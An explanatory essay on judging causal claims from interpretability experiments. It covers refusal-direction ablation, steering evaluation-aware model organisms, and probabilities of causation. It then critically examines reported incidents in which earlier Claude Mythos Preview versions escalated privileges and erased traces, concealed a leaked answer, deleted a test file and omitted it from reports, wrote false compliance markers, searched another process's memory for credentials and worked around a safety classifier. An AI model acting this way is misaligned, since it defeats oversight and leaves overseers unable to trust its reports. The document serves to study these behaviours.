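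Perpendicular directions can still interact, and removing one sometimes weakened another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that could be removed without changing the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together bypassed refusal more often than removing the original direction. Adding text to the prompt could also weaken one of the directions, so weakening it doesn't require an intervention.

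After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The direction that Arditi and colleagues identified helps produce refusals of harmful requests, but the word "single" in their title is an overstatement.

### A model with a known habit

Safety researchers would like to use steering to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was being evaluated. In some cases, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in staged scenarios. The steering may have shown how the model would act outside a test, or the steering vector may have directly made misaligned actions more likely.

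Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model they had trained to have a known habit. They first trained it on documents saying that it writes type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not during deployment. Other documents said a particular cue always means a test. Further training then reinforced the model's use of type hints in evaluations.

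The finished model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering suppressed this difference, so the model behaved in evaluations as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not have captured the new behavior.

Researchers already know the model's habit, so they have a correct answer to compare with the steered behaviour. Type hints are harmless, so a vector that merely encouraged misconduct would not explain why they disappeared. General damage to the model's coding could explain it, so coherence checks are still necessary. The result supports the claim that the direction is causally involved in this model's behaviour, but a habit that arises in ordinary training may work differently. Nobody has a similar correct answer for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has also steered.

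In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried one of Hua and colleagues' directions on another specially trained model. This model adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, but its training discouraged it from mentioning tests in words. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
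|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

On exam questions, steering towards deployment barely reduced the signs, but a sentence in the prompt almost eliminated them. Researchers who saw so little change after steering an unfamiliar model this way might wrongly conclude that recognising a test hardly affected its answers.

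Donnelly and colleagues also used the direction as a probe, reading it just before the model began to reason. Steering along the direction made the sign more or less common, but the probe did not reliably predict whether the sign would appear. Its median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance.

Even the sign is an imperfect indicator of what the model recognised. Its appearance had a correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but −0.09 with remarks that somebody might be testing the model's behaviour.

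## Whether a representation mattered in one particular episode

Most of the experiments so far measure averages. If ablating a feature makes an agent delete fewer files across 200 test projects, that supports a general causal claim. It doesn't establish the singular causal claim that the feature made the difference on one occasion, such as when the agent deleted the log of failed safety tests. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) illustrates the distinction by contrasting the general claim that lightning can cause forest fires with the singular claim that arson caused the fire of 10 June 2000.

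Forensic activity propositions concern single events, because a court wants to know whether this suspect stabbed this victim. Forensic scientists evaluate them using averages from experiments, such as how often a handshake transfers DNA, and interpretability researchers similarly have to reason from many runs to one. But the court doesn't know whether the suspect held the knife, while the record of the agent's run contains both the active feature and the deletion. The only doubt is whether the deletion depended on the feature.

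### The probability of necessity

Pearl's probability of necessity, or PN, measures this dependence. It is the probability that a behaviour would not have occurred without the feature, given that the feature was present and the behaviour did occur:

PN = P(no behaviour if the feature were removed | feature present and behaviour occurred)

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40% of runs with the feature intact and 30% with it removed. Imagine 100 runs, each with its own random draws, so that each has one definite outcome with the feature and one without it. Researchers see only one of the two outcomes for each run, so they can't count how many runs depend on the feature. The table gives two sets of counts that fit these percentages.

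| When the behaviour occurs | Removal never causes it | Removal causes it as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the feature | 30 runs | 0 runs |
| Only with the feature | 10 runs | 40 runs |
| Only without the feature | 0 runs | 30 runs |
| Never | 60 runs | 30 runs |

Let b be the number of runs that show the behaviour only when the feature is present, and c the number that show it only when the feature is removed. Runs that show the behaviour either way count towards both the 40 with the feature and the 30 without it, so b − c = 40 − 30 = 10. If removing the feature never causes the behaviour, c is 0 and b is 10. The feature was then necessary for the behaviour in 10 of the 40 runs where it occurred with the feature present, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 25%. Without that assumption, b can be anything from 10 to 40, and PN anything from 25% to 100%.

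Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If the behaviour has probability p with the feature and q without it,

max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

These bounds assume that the percentages are exact and that the two groups of runs differ only in the removal, which researchers can ensure by using the same prompts for both. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten the bounds without more data or assumptions.

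It is risky to assume that removing a representation from a neural network never causes the behaviour. In some of Tan and colleagues' tests, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, and ablation may well have similarly mixed effects.

A large effect leaves less doubt. In the earlier example, ablation cut deletions of the log from 90 in 100 restarts to 30. The lower bound on PN is 60/90, or 67%. The upper bound is 70/90, or 78%, because only 70 of the ablated runs lack a deletion. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. More than doubling the risk puts the lower bound above 50%, which matches the legal standard of "more probable than not". The deletion rate triples with the feature intact, so the example meets this rule. A rise from 30% to 40% would not meet it, although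 PN could still be above 50%.

Further measurements can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the 40% is an average of 80% on half of the prompts and 0% on the other half, and ablation changes these rates to 50% and 10%. All the original cases come from the first half, where ablation stops the behaviour in at least 30 and at most 50 of every 80 cases, so PN is between 37.5% and 62.5%. The rise from 0% to 10% in the second half also proves that ablation sometimes causes the behaviour. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds.

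The result also depends on whether the feature was active in every run. Suppose it fires in only 20 of the 100 runs, and 15 of those 20 contain the behaviour. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so the whole drop of 10 must come from the 20 runs where it fired. The behaviour therefore depended on the feature in at least 10 of those 15 runs, or 67%, instead of 25%.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests that the drug caused only about one in eight deaths among its users. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who didn't. At the trial rate of 1.4%, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it already account for all 28, so both users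 who died would have survived without it. The trial figures were misleading because terminally ill patients tended to avoid the drug. Tests in which researchers choose the prompts can mislead in the same way about episodes where a feature became active in ordinary use.

### Hard cases for "it would not have happened otherwise"

PN is the probability that an event passes the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the event. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, such as when two arsonists each drop a match and either match alone would have burned down the forest. Neither act passes, though the forest burned. The test also fails in cases of preemption, such as when one fire destroys a house just before another would have.

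Halpern and Pearl replace the but-for test with a definition of an "actual cause". Slightly simplified, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There are other variables that one can hold at chosen values so that the outcome depends on X. Holding them there must not stop the outcome while X is present, even if the remaining variables keep their original values.
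3. X contains nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire.

Suppose the agent deletes the log if it has information about concealment or if the log is on a list of temporary files, and both are true. The deletion is overdetermined, so removing the information alone would not prevent it. But if the log were not on the list, the agent would delete it if it had the information and not otherwise. The information is therefore an actual cause of the deletion, and by the same reasoning, so is the log's presence on the list.

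*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts a later version of the definition, which allows variables to be held only at their actual values. The log then has to stay on the list, and only removing both reasons would save it. Under this version, the two reasons together are the cause, and the concealment information is one of them.

Backup components produce preemption. Suppose a main attention head promotes deleting the log, and a backup head would do so only if the main head were silent. Ablating the main head activates the backup, so the agent deletes the log anyway. To apply the definition of an actual cause, researchers can ablate the main head again while holding the backup at its original value of zero, by copying the backup's output from the original run into the ablated one. The agent no longer deletes the log, so the main head was an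 actual cause. The backup was not, because it did nothing in the original run.

A cause can also both promote and prevent the same outcome. Suppose the concealment information adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of deletion but also activates a "caution" component that subtracts 3. The clean-up instruction adds 1, and the agent deletes the log if the total is above 0. The total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 with the information and 1 without it, so ablation shows no effect. But removing the information while holding the caution component at −3 lowers the total to −2, and the agent keeps the log. The information therefore counts as an actual cause of the deletion.

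This last verdict is harder to accept, because the information also produced the caution that it overcame. A developer who trained the information away would see just as many deletions. A report on such a case should describe the two effects separately, because "the information caused the deletion" would mislead most readers.

What counts as a cause under this definition also depends on which variables the model includes. If a causal model of the network leaves out the backup head, there is nothing to hold at zero, and the main head no longer counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. It is more of a problem in a network with thousands of components, where a researcher who searches long enough may find a set of components to freeze that makes almost any feature matter. Specialists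 also disagree about the definition. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of preemption and overdetermination.

### Repeating a run with the same random numbers

Apart from small numerical differences between computers, a model's output depends only on its weights, its input and the random numbers used by the sampler (the software that picks each token). An ordinary rerun draws new random numbers, so it differs from the original run by more than the one detail we changed.

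Two research groups worked out how to keep those random numbers fixed. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the state of the random number generator at every step, change part of the text, and generate the rest with the stored states. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough, because the new run begins partway through the text and would apply the first random numbers to the wrong tokens.

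In one illustration, a model outputs that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model generates the rest with new random numbers, the new text may thank the user for asking. If the model reuses the original random numbers, the text continues that purple is the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing, changing the score an essay should earn while keeping the essay otherwise similar.

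Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model instead of the text. If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate a text, they draw numbers at random from those that would have produced it. This gives a range of possible reruns rather than a single one.

### The same run without which concept?

The rerun is exact, but researchers still have to decide what to change. In the earlier ablation example, the logit difference between deleting and keeping a file was 2.2, and it became −3, 1 or −1 depending on what replaced the concealment direction. Suppose the logit for keeping the file is always 0, and the sampler happened to add 0.4 to "delete" and 0.9 to "keep", so the total for "keep" is 0.9 in every case.

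| Replacement | Logit for "delete" | Total for "delete" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.6 | Delete |
| Zero | −3 | −2.6 | Keep |
| Mean | 1 | 1.4 | Delete |
| Resample | −1 | −0.6 | Keep |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same run. Whether the agent would have deleted the file "without the concealment information" depends on which row we use to represent the absence of that information. Rewriting the employee's note would also remove the information, and could give another answer.

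An edit may also change more than its target. Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT to alter GPT-2 XL's weights so that the Louvre would be in Rome. They then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, keeping the random numbers consistent with the original text. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the museum in Rome, and many changed in other ways. In one, a visitor who had noticed a strange black circle in the museum now found a ruined silver sculpture. On unrelated Wikipedia openings, the edit still changed roughly 10% to 15% of the text, though MEMIT was the most precise of the methods tested.

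The answer can also depend on the sampler. Suppose the agent's next token is "keep", "delete" or "ask", with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Removing a feature changes these to 60%, 30% and 10%. A simple sampler divides a scale from 0 to 100 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then picks the token whose range contains a random number. If "delete" comes first, it covers 0 to 40 before the removal and 0 to 30 after it. A quarter of the numbers that led to a deletion now lead to something else, so PN is 25%. If the order is "keep", "delete", "ask", then "delete" covers 30 to 70 before and 60 to 90 after. Only the numbers from 60 to 70 produce a deletion both times, so PN is 75%. Sampling with the Gumbel-max trick gives a PN of 33%.

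All three samplers use the same network and give any particular token the same probability, so no amount of ordinary output could distinguish them. The result of a same-noise rerun therefore depends partly on the sampling software, and it would be odd to attribute a deletion to a model's internal representation because of the order in which the software lists tokens.

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-max trick because it avoids this dependence on order. It also switches to a different token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one, though Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other samplers share this property. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the noise always makes the original token more likely than fresh noise would. This biases reruns towards the conclusion that the model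 would have done the same thing anyway. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text, so if the edited run uses one extra word early on, every later number applies to a different part of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about singular claims, writing that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their account, evaluating a counterfactual means inferring the background conditions of the actual run, changing one variable, and recomputing the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Standard patching performs only the second of these steps, because it has no causal model specifying what to hold fixed.

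This seems too pessimistic for a narrow claim. If researchers have the weights, the full input and the sampler's random numbers, they have no hidden background conditions left to infer. By rerunning the agent, they can verify that it would have kept the file if the activation in layer 20 had been (1.44, −1.08) instead of (3, 1). But Joshi and colleagues are right about the claim people usually want to make, that the agent would have kept the file if it had lacked information about concealment. No single activation corresponds to that condition, so researchers have to assume one, and the rerun doesn't test that assumption. Outside a laboratory, the random numbers are often missing as well.

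### Cutting a transcript before the act

In practice, researchers more often resample a transcript with fresh random numbers, as Anthropic has done with Claude. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the transcript just before the act.
2. Generate many continuations from the cut and count how often the act occurs.
3. Make one edit, either to the text before the cut or to the model's activations, and generate the same number of continuations.
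4. Compare the two rates.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a version of this to measure how sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. It compares continuations that keep a sentence with continuations that replace it, to see how much more often a given later sentence appears when the earlier one is kept.

The result is still an average, but over continuations of one transcript rather than over many projects, which makes it much more relevant to the episode. If the deletion rate from the cut falls from 90% to 30%, the bounds of 67% and 78% apply to deletions from that point. The percentage of edited runs without a deletion is a different quantity from PN. In the three-token example, 70% of edited runs with fresh noise don't delete the file, while PN ranges from 25% to 75% depending on which of the described samplers is used.

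Detecting a small effect takes many continuations. With 100 in each group, the difference between 40% and 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The behavior that worries developers is often rare even in continuations from the cut. If the agent deletes the log in only 2% of them, 100 continuations will contain about two deletions, which is too few for a reliable comparison between groups.

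The effect of an edit also depends on where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts usually had little effect on the final decision. Resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning had larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped entirely. A model may ignore or override text that it would not have written at that point, so a failed handwritten edit is weak evidence that the content doesn't matter. But a sentence of doubt that the model wrote may also introduce a new plan, and the plan could be what changes the decision.

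Removed content can also come back a few lines later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues counted how many rounds of resampling it took to keep the content out. Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, while planning statements were harder to remove.

To test whether an internal representation mattered, researchers have to leave the text unchanged and ablate or patch the activations while the model continues, because editing the text only tests whether the text mattered. They also have to decide whether to edit the activations at earlier tokens, such as those of the employee's note, because activations left unedited there can still affect the model's processing of later tokens.

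The hardest choice may be where to cut the chain of reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each chain of reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had gradually shaped the reasoning, and its influence remained after the hint was removed.

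If the agent wrote a page of reasoning after reading the employee's note, removing the note just before the delete command would leave that reasoning in place, and the deletion rate might hardly change. Cutting the transcript before the agent read the note would capture the note's full influence. But many of those continuations would never reach the point where the agent considers deleting the log, so they would be weaker evidence about the deletion that took place. Researchers can cut at several points and report the deletion rate from each, which at least shows when the deletion became likely.

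## Claims that a model knew, intended or concealed: the Claude Mythos Preview findings

Even if reruns established that, without the information about concealment, the agent would have kept the log of failed safety tests, they would not establish whether it was hiding the tests from the auditors or removing confidential files as instructed. A claim about the agent's conduct has to specify which of the two it was doing.

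Ablation can't separate these two accounts, as the earlier calculation showed, but changing the agent's circumstances might. Suppose researchers restart the agent 100 times with a line added to the prompt stating that the auditors have no access to this project. An agent that deletes the log to hide it would no longer need to, but one that is removing confidential files still would. If a clear drop in deletions has a probability of 0.6 if the agent was hiding the tests and 0.1 if it was removing confidential files, the likelihood ratio is 6. A drop would then raise the odds that the agent was hiding the tests from 1:4 (20%) to 6:4 (60%).

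### Deception, awareness and intent

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mahon gives a traditional definition of deception: intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This excludes honest mistakes and lies that nobody believes. In a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a system deceives if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition avoids questions about what the system believes, but it requires a pattern, so a single false statement doesn't qualify.

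Also in 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept belief and intention in the definition but tied both to behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true. It intends an outcome if another action would serve it just as well were that outcome already guaranteed. The extra line about the auditors' access is a test of intention in this sense, because it guarantees that the auditors won't see the log and so leaves the agent free to keep it.

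Intending a result differs from expecting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman compares a bomber who aims to kill civilians with one who aims at a munitions factory and knows that civilians will die. Only the first would avoid doing something that would make the civilians leave. Criminal codes similarly distinguish between acting purposely, knowingly, and recklessly, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A finding that a model "knew" it was breaking a rule is therefore weaker than a finding that it intended to break one.

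"Awareness" is harder to define because it can refer to experience. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes what an experience feels like from what he calls access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. In this second sense, a model is aware that an action breaks a rule if it can use that information in several ways, such as refusing, warning the user, or answering a question about the rule. An active feature is not enough to show this, because later layers may not use it. A claim of awareness therefore needs evidence that the feature is causally involved, preferably in more than one behaviour.

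Some researchers doubt that these words suit models. Murray Shanahan has argued that a language model by itself only predicts which words are likely to come next, so it is misleading to say that it "knows" or "believes" things in the full human sense. He and two colleagues later suggested describing a chatbot as playing a role. On that view, a model that writes a deceptive message may be playing a deceptive character without having any aims of its own. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, argued that it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to a system if this helps to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, a player might say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

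The disagreement matters less for an agent that can delete files, since a deleted log is gone whether or not the agent was playing a part. The role-play view is still a reason to distrust evidence from a single scenario, because a different prompt may produce a different character. Behavioural definitions let researchers test claims about conduct without settling what a model is, but readers will usually take the terms in their ordinary sense. Someone who reads that a model "was aware" of wrongdoing will probably take this to mean more than that information was available to several later computations.

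Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview defines evaluation awareness as "latent" when tools that read the model's internals suggest that it thinks it is in an evaluation, and as "unverbalized" when the model also doesn't mention this in its text. The definition makes cases easier to count, but it turns a reading from those tools into a statement about what the model thinks. The white-box section, which covers tests on model internals, has no comparable definition of awareness of wrongdoing.

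### Two cover-ups

The most serious findings concern two sessions in which earlier versions of the model broke a restriction and then obscured what they had done. Anthropic reports that it has not seen this behavior in the final version.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have. It called its approach "sneaky" and arranged for the traces to disappear afterwards. A comment in its code gave the harmless reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" fired during the clean-up, and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for it.

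In the other session, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted that number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval around its answer, reasoning in its text that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

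Anthropic concludes that the model internally represented its action as a rule violation and then took steps to obscure it. The readings support the first part, a presence claim, reasonably well, but they add little support for the second, a conduct claim. Anthropic reports no experiment that weakened these features to see whether the model would have disclosed more.

The model's written reasoning is better evidence of concealment in the database session than the features are. Macar and colleagues found that a stated motive can have hardly any effect on what a model does, while sentences that set out a plan have more effect, and the remark about the interval is close to a plan. The features add little to that remark, because they would probably fire on such a sentence even if the model were only working out which interval would be credible.

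Anthropic also points to the timing. No worrying feature was active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident, whereas features for cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. These features were therefore not firing throughout the session. But the text contained a forbidden answer from that moment, so the same features might fire in a model that was about to disclose it. The most useful comparison would be with sessions in which the model saw a leaked answer and disclosed it. If the features are just as active there, they indicate a leak rather than concealment.

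For the permissions session, researchers could let the model make the same edit with full authorisation and see whether it still removes the traces. If it does, its harmless explanation is more believable.

Even a successful conduct claim about these sessions would be limited. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of the same model, refers to "active obfuscation in rare cases" by previous versions, but Anthropic does not believe that the model has dangerous, coherent goals of its own. A "concealment" feature might fire equally whether the model is hiding a shortcut it took to finish a user's task or hiding a long-term plan.

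### Labels that sound like verdicts

In some of the other incidents, the interpretation depends heavily on a feature's label. In one training episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered doing this. Anthropic describes the missing tool as an implied restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". But nobody had meant to impose a restriction, and emptying the files produced a valid solution. The feature might respond to workarounds in general, or to situations in which people tend to apologise, so the label alone doesn't establish whether the model's state amounted to a moral judgement.

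Anthropic is more careful about an episode in which a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflect getting around a check, but not a view that doing so was wrong. The classifier also blocked the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script.

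In a third case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials where it had not been invited to look, including the memory of another running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code became active. Anthropic finds no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, but writes that the readings indicate awareness that those actions might be unsafe or cross boundaries.

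Other features in that session were related to persisting after failure, trying a fallback, and discovering a reward. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to meet the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. That would be a claim about motive, but the features it rests on would probably also fire in any long, frustrating and eventually successful search for a bug.

### Reasoning about a grader

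During training, a grader, which may be software or another model, often scores a model's work. Anthropic describes two episodes in which the verbalizer's output referred to a grader but the model's own text did not.

In one case, the instructions forbade macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used macros anyway and put a variable at the top of its script to indicate that it had used none. The verbalizer's descriptions included a "compliance marker" meant to signal to potential checkers. In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is not the same as modifying one. It left the deletion out of its final report. About 10% of the tokens Anthropic examined produced descriptions that mentioned a grader.

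Anthropic states that it did not test whether this latent awareness affected the model's output, so both findings remain presence claims. The second also has an obvious alternative explanation. The prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, and the verbalizer's reference to grading could come from that sentence. The false variable is better evidence of deception than the verbalizer readings. The program never uses it, so its only apparent purpose is to inform a reader, and the information is false. However, the model may have been restating its instructions out of habit.

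Researchers could test the grader account by stating in the prompt that nobody will check the script and counting how often the false declaration still appears. They could also weaken the model's representation of grading and resample from just before the script begins.

### Calm and destructive actions

Anthropic tested for causal involvement as well as presence in the case of destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody asked the model to delete or changing a live database in response to a question. It resampled transcripts from just before such an action while steering the model with a large panel of vectors. The panel included emotion vectors, derived from stories in which characters feel a given emotion, and persona vectors, derived from prompts that ask the model to act with a given personality. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

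| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The result for positive emotions surprised Anthropic. It explains that negative emotion leads to rumination and a weaker sense of agency in people, so the negative-emotion vectors may make the model stop and think, while the positive ones make it act at once. Deliberation in general made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew the model's attention to the risks.

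Anthropic then compared unsteered runs in which the model took a destructive action with similar transcripts in which it paused to think. In the steps before the destructive action, activation was higher along the positive-emotion vectors and lower along the negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors. Activation along these vectors therefore varies in ordinary runs in the way the steering results predict, which steering alone could not have established.

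Together, the two results support an involvement claim on average, namely that states along these directions influence how often this version of the model acts destructively. However, Anthropic chose the three groups from a large panel after seeing which had effects, and it describes no control vectors for this experiment. It also reports the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. If the unsteered rate is 40%, a difference of 20 points could mean that adding the vector raises the rate to 60% and subtracting it does nothing, or that subtracting it lowers the rate to 20% and adding it does nothing. The second case would be better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction. Anthropic also does not compare the strength of its steering with the size of the natural differences.

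If anything, these findings suggest that the model was not aiming to cause harm. An agent that destroys data because it failed to stop and think is more like a careless person than a malicious one, and if it had information about the risk and went ahead, the closest legal comparison is recklessness. The experiment also doesn't establish that the model felt calm, because the vectors represent emotion concepts taken from stories about characters.

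### Behaviour when the model may suspect a test

Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos Preview appeared to recognise its automated audits as tests. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, it found some form of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model's text did not mention a test. For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use and found latent awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. This is a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate, although Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

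On these figures, a reading of latent awareness is a good sign that a turn came from an audit. The figures don't establish whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most unverbalized awareness and the rest.

It then inhibited three vectors in an earlier version of the model. These came, respectively, from contrasting prompts about whether an agent realises it is being tested, whether output is monitored, and whether an agent behaves differently when observed. The steered model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse. Deception rose only slightly, through marginal changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less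 than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The result supports an involvement claim on average for misuse and a much weaker one for deception. As controls, Anthropic used steering vectors that it calls random but that come from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls help establish whether steering in general makes the model misbehave, but not whether the vector about behaving differently when observed also carries information about dishonesty. If it does, steering with it would give the same result without changing what the model recognised.

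The corresponding conduct claim would be that the model behaves well in tests in order to pass them. Another explanation is that cues that it is being tested remind the model of safety, as a speed camera sign may remind a driver of the limit. Inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested should increase misbehaviour under either explanation, so the experiment can't show which is right. Researchers would learn more by varying what the model stands to gain, for example by telling it in some runs that a good result leads to a wider release and in others that the result has no consequences.

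### A feature that suppresses an act in both directions

The search for credentials is the clearest example of why an active feature should not be assumed to drive the model's behaviour. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during that session and peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive method. The obvious inference is that the feature helped cause the search and that strengthening it would cause more searching.

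When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model searched much less. It often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Inhibiting the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the model didn't consider looking for credentials where it shouldn't and pursued the task by ordinary means. The output was still coherent at the strengths that produced refusals, so general damage to the model does not explain the refusals.

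Anthropic suggests that the feature makes the risky idea more salient and also carries a negative connotation that can trigger refusal when it is strong enough. A toy model with invented numbers has the same pattern. In it, the agent performs a risky act only if it considers the act and doesn't then refuse.

| Strength of the feature | Considers the act | Refuses after considering it | Performs the act |
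|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inhibited) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 (ordinary) | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| 2 (amplified) | 90% | 70% | 27% |
| 3 (strongly amplified) | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The feature at ordinary strength makes the act far more common than it would be without the feature. Strengthening the feature further would make the act less common, because it would have led to a refusal. So "the feature promotes the act" is true of the change from absence to ordinary strength and false of the change from ordinary to greater strength, although the activation in the transcript is 1 in both comparisons. If the ordinary strength had been lower, a moderate increase would have raised the rate before a larger one reduced it. Anthropic saw this rise and fall in some other settings.

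A researcher who had only the transcript could interpret the active feature as either the idea behind the act or a warning that the model overrode. The feature would be active during the act under both interpretations, so its activity has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them. The appropriate remedy also depends on which interpretation is correct. A developer who believed the first might train the model to weaken the feature, which might also weaken refusals of other dangerous requests.

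The experiment supports awareness, in Block's sense, better than anything in the two cover-ups does. Adding the feature led the model to call the task unsafe and decline it, so the information can affect both speech and action. It is still unclear whether the information was available to both at the feature's ordinary strength, when the model went ahead with the task.

As further evidence of the negative connotation, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent negative, agitated emotions, and that the top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But their cosine similarity to the feature is only 0.13, so each accounts for about 1.7% of the feature direction's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions probably also resemble one another, so ten matches are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. The steering curve comes from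 one transcript.

Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An experiment on an early version therefore can't establish what the same feature does in the released model. Anthropic had more success tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples that rewarded something very similar.

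### Anthropic's reasons for its readings

Anthropic warns that verbalizer output may include made-up details, and it treats a concept as solidly supported only if it appears in that output consistently, especially at several token positions. This is a sensible standard for presence, and Anthropic words the claim accordingly, saying that the concept is represented in the activations.

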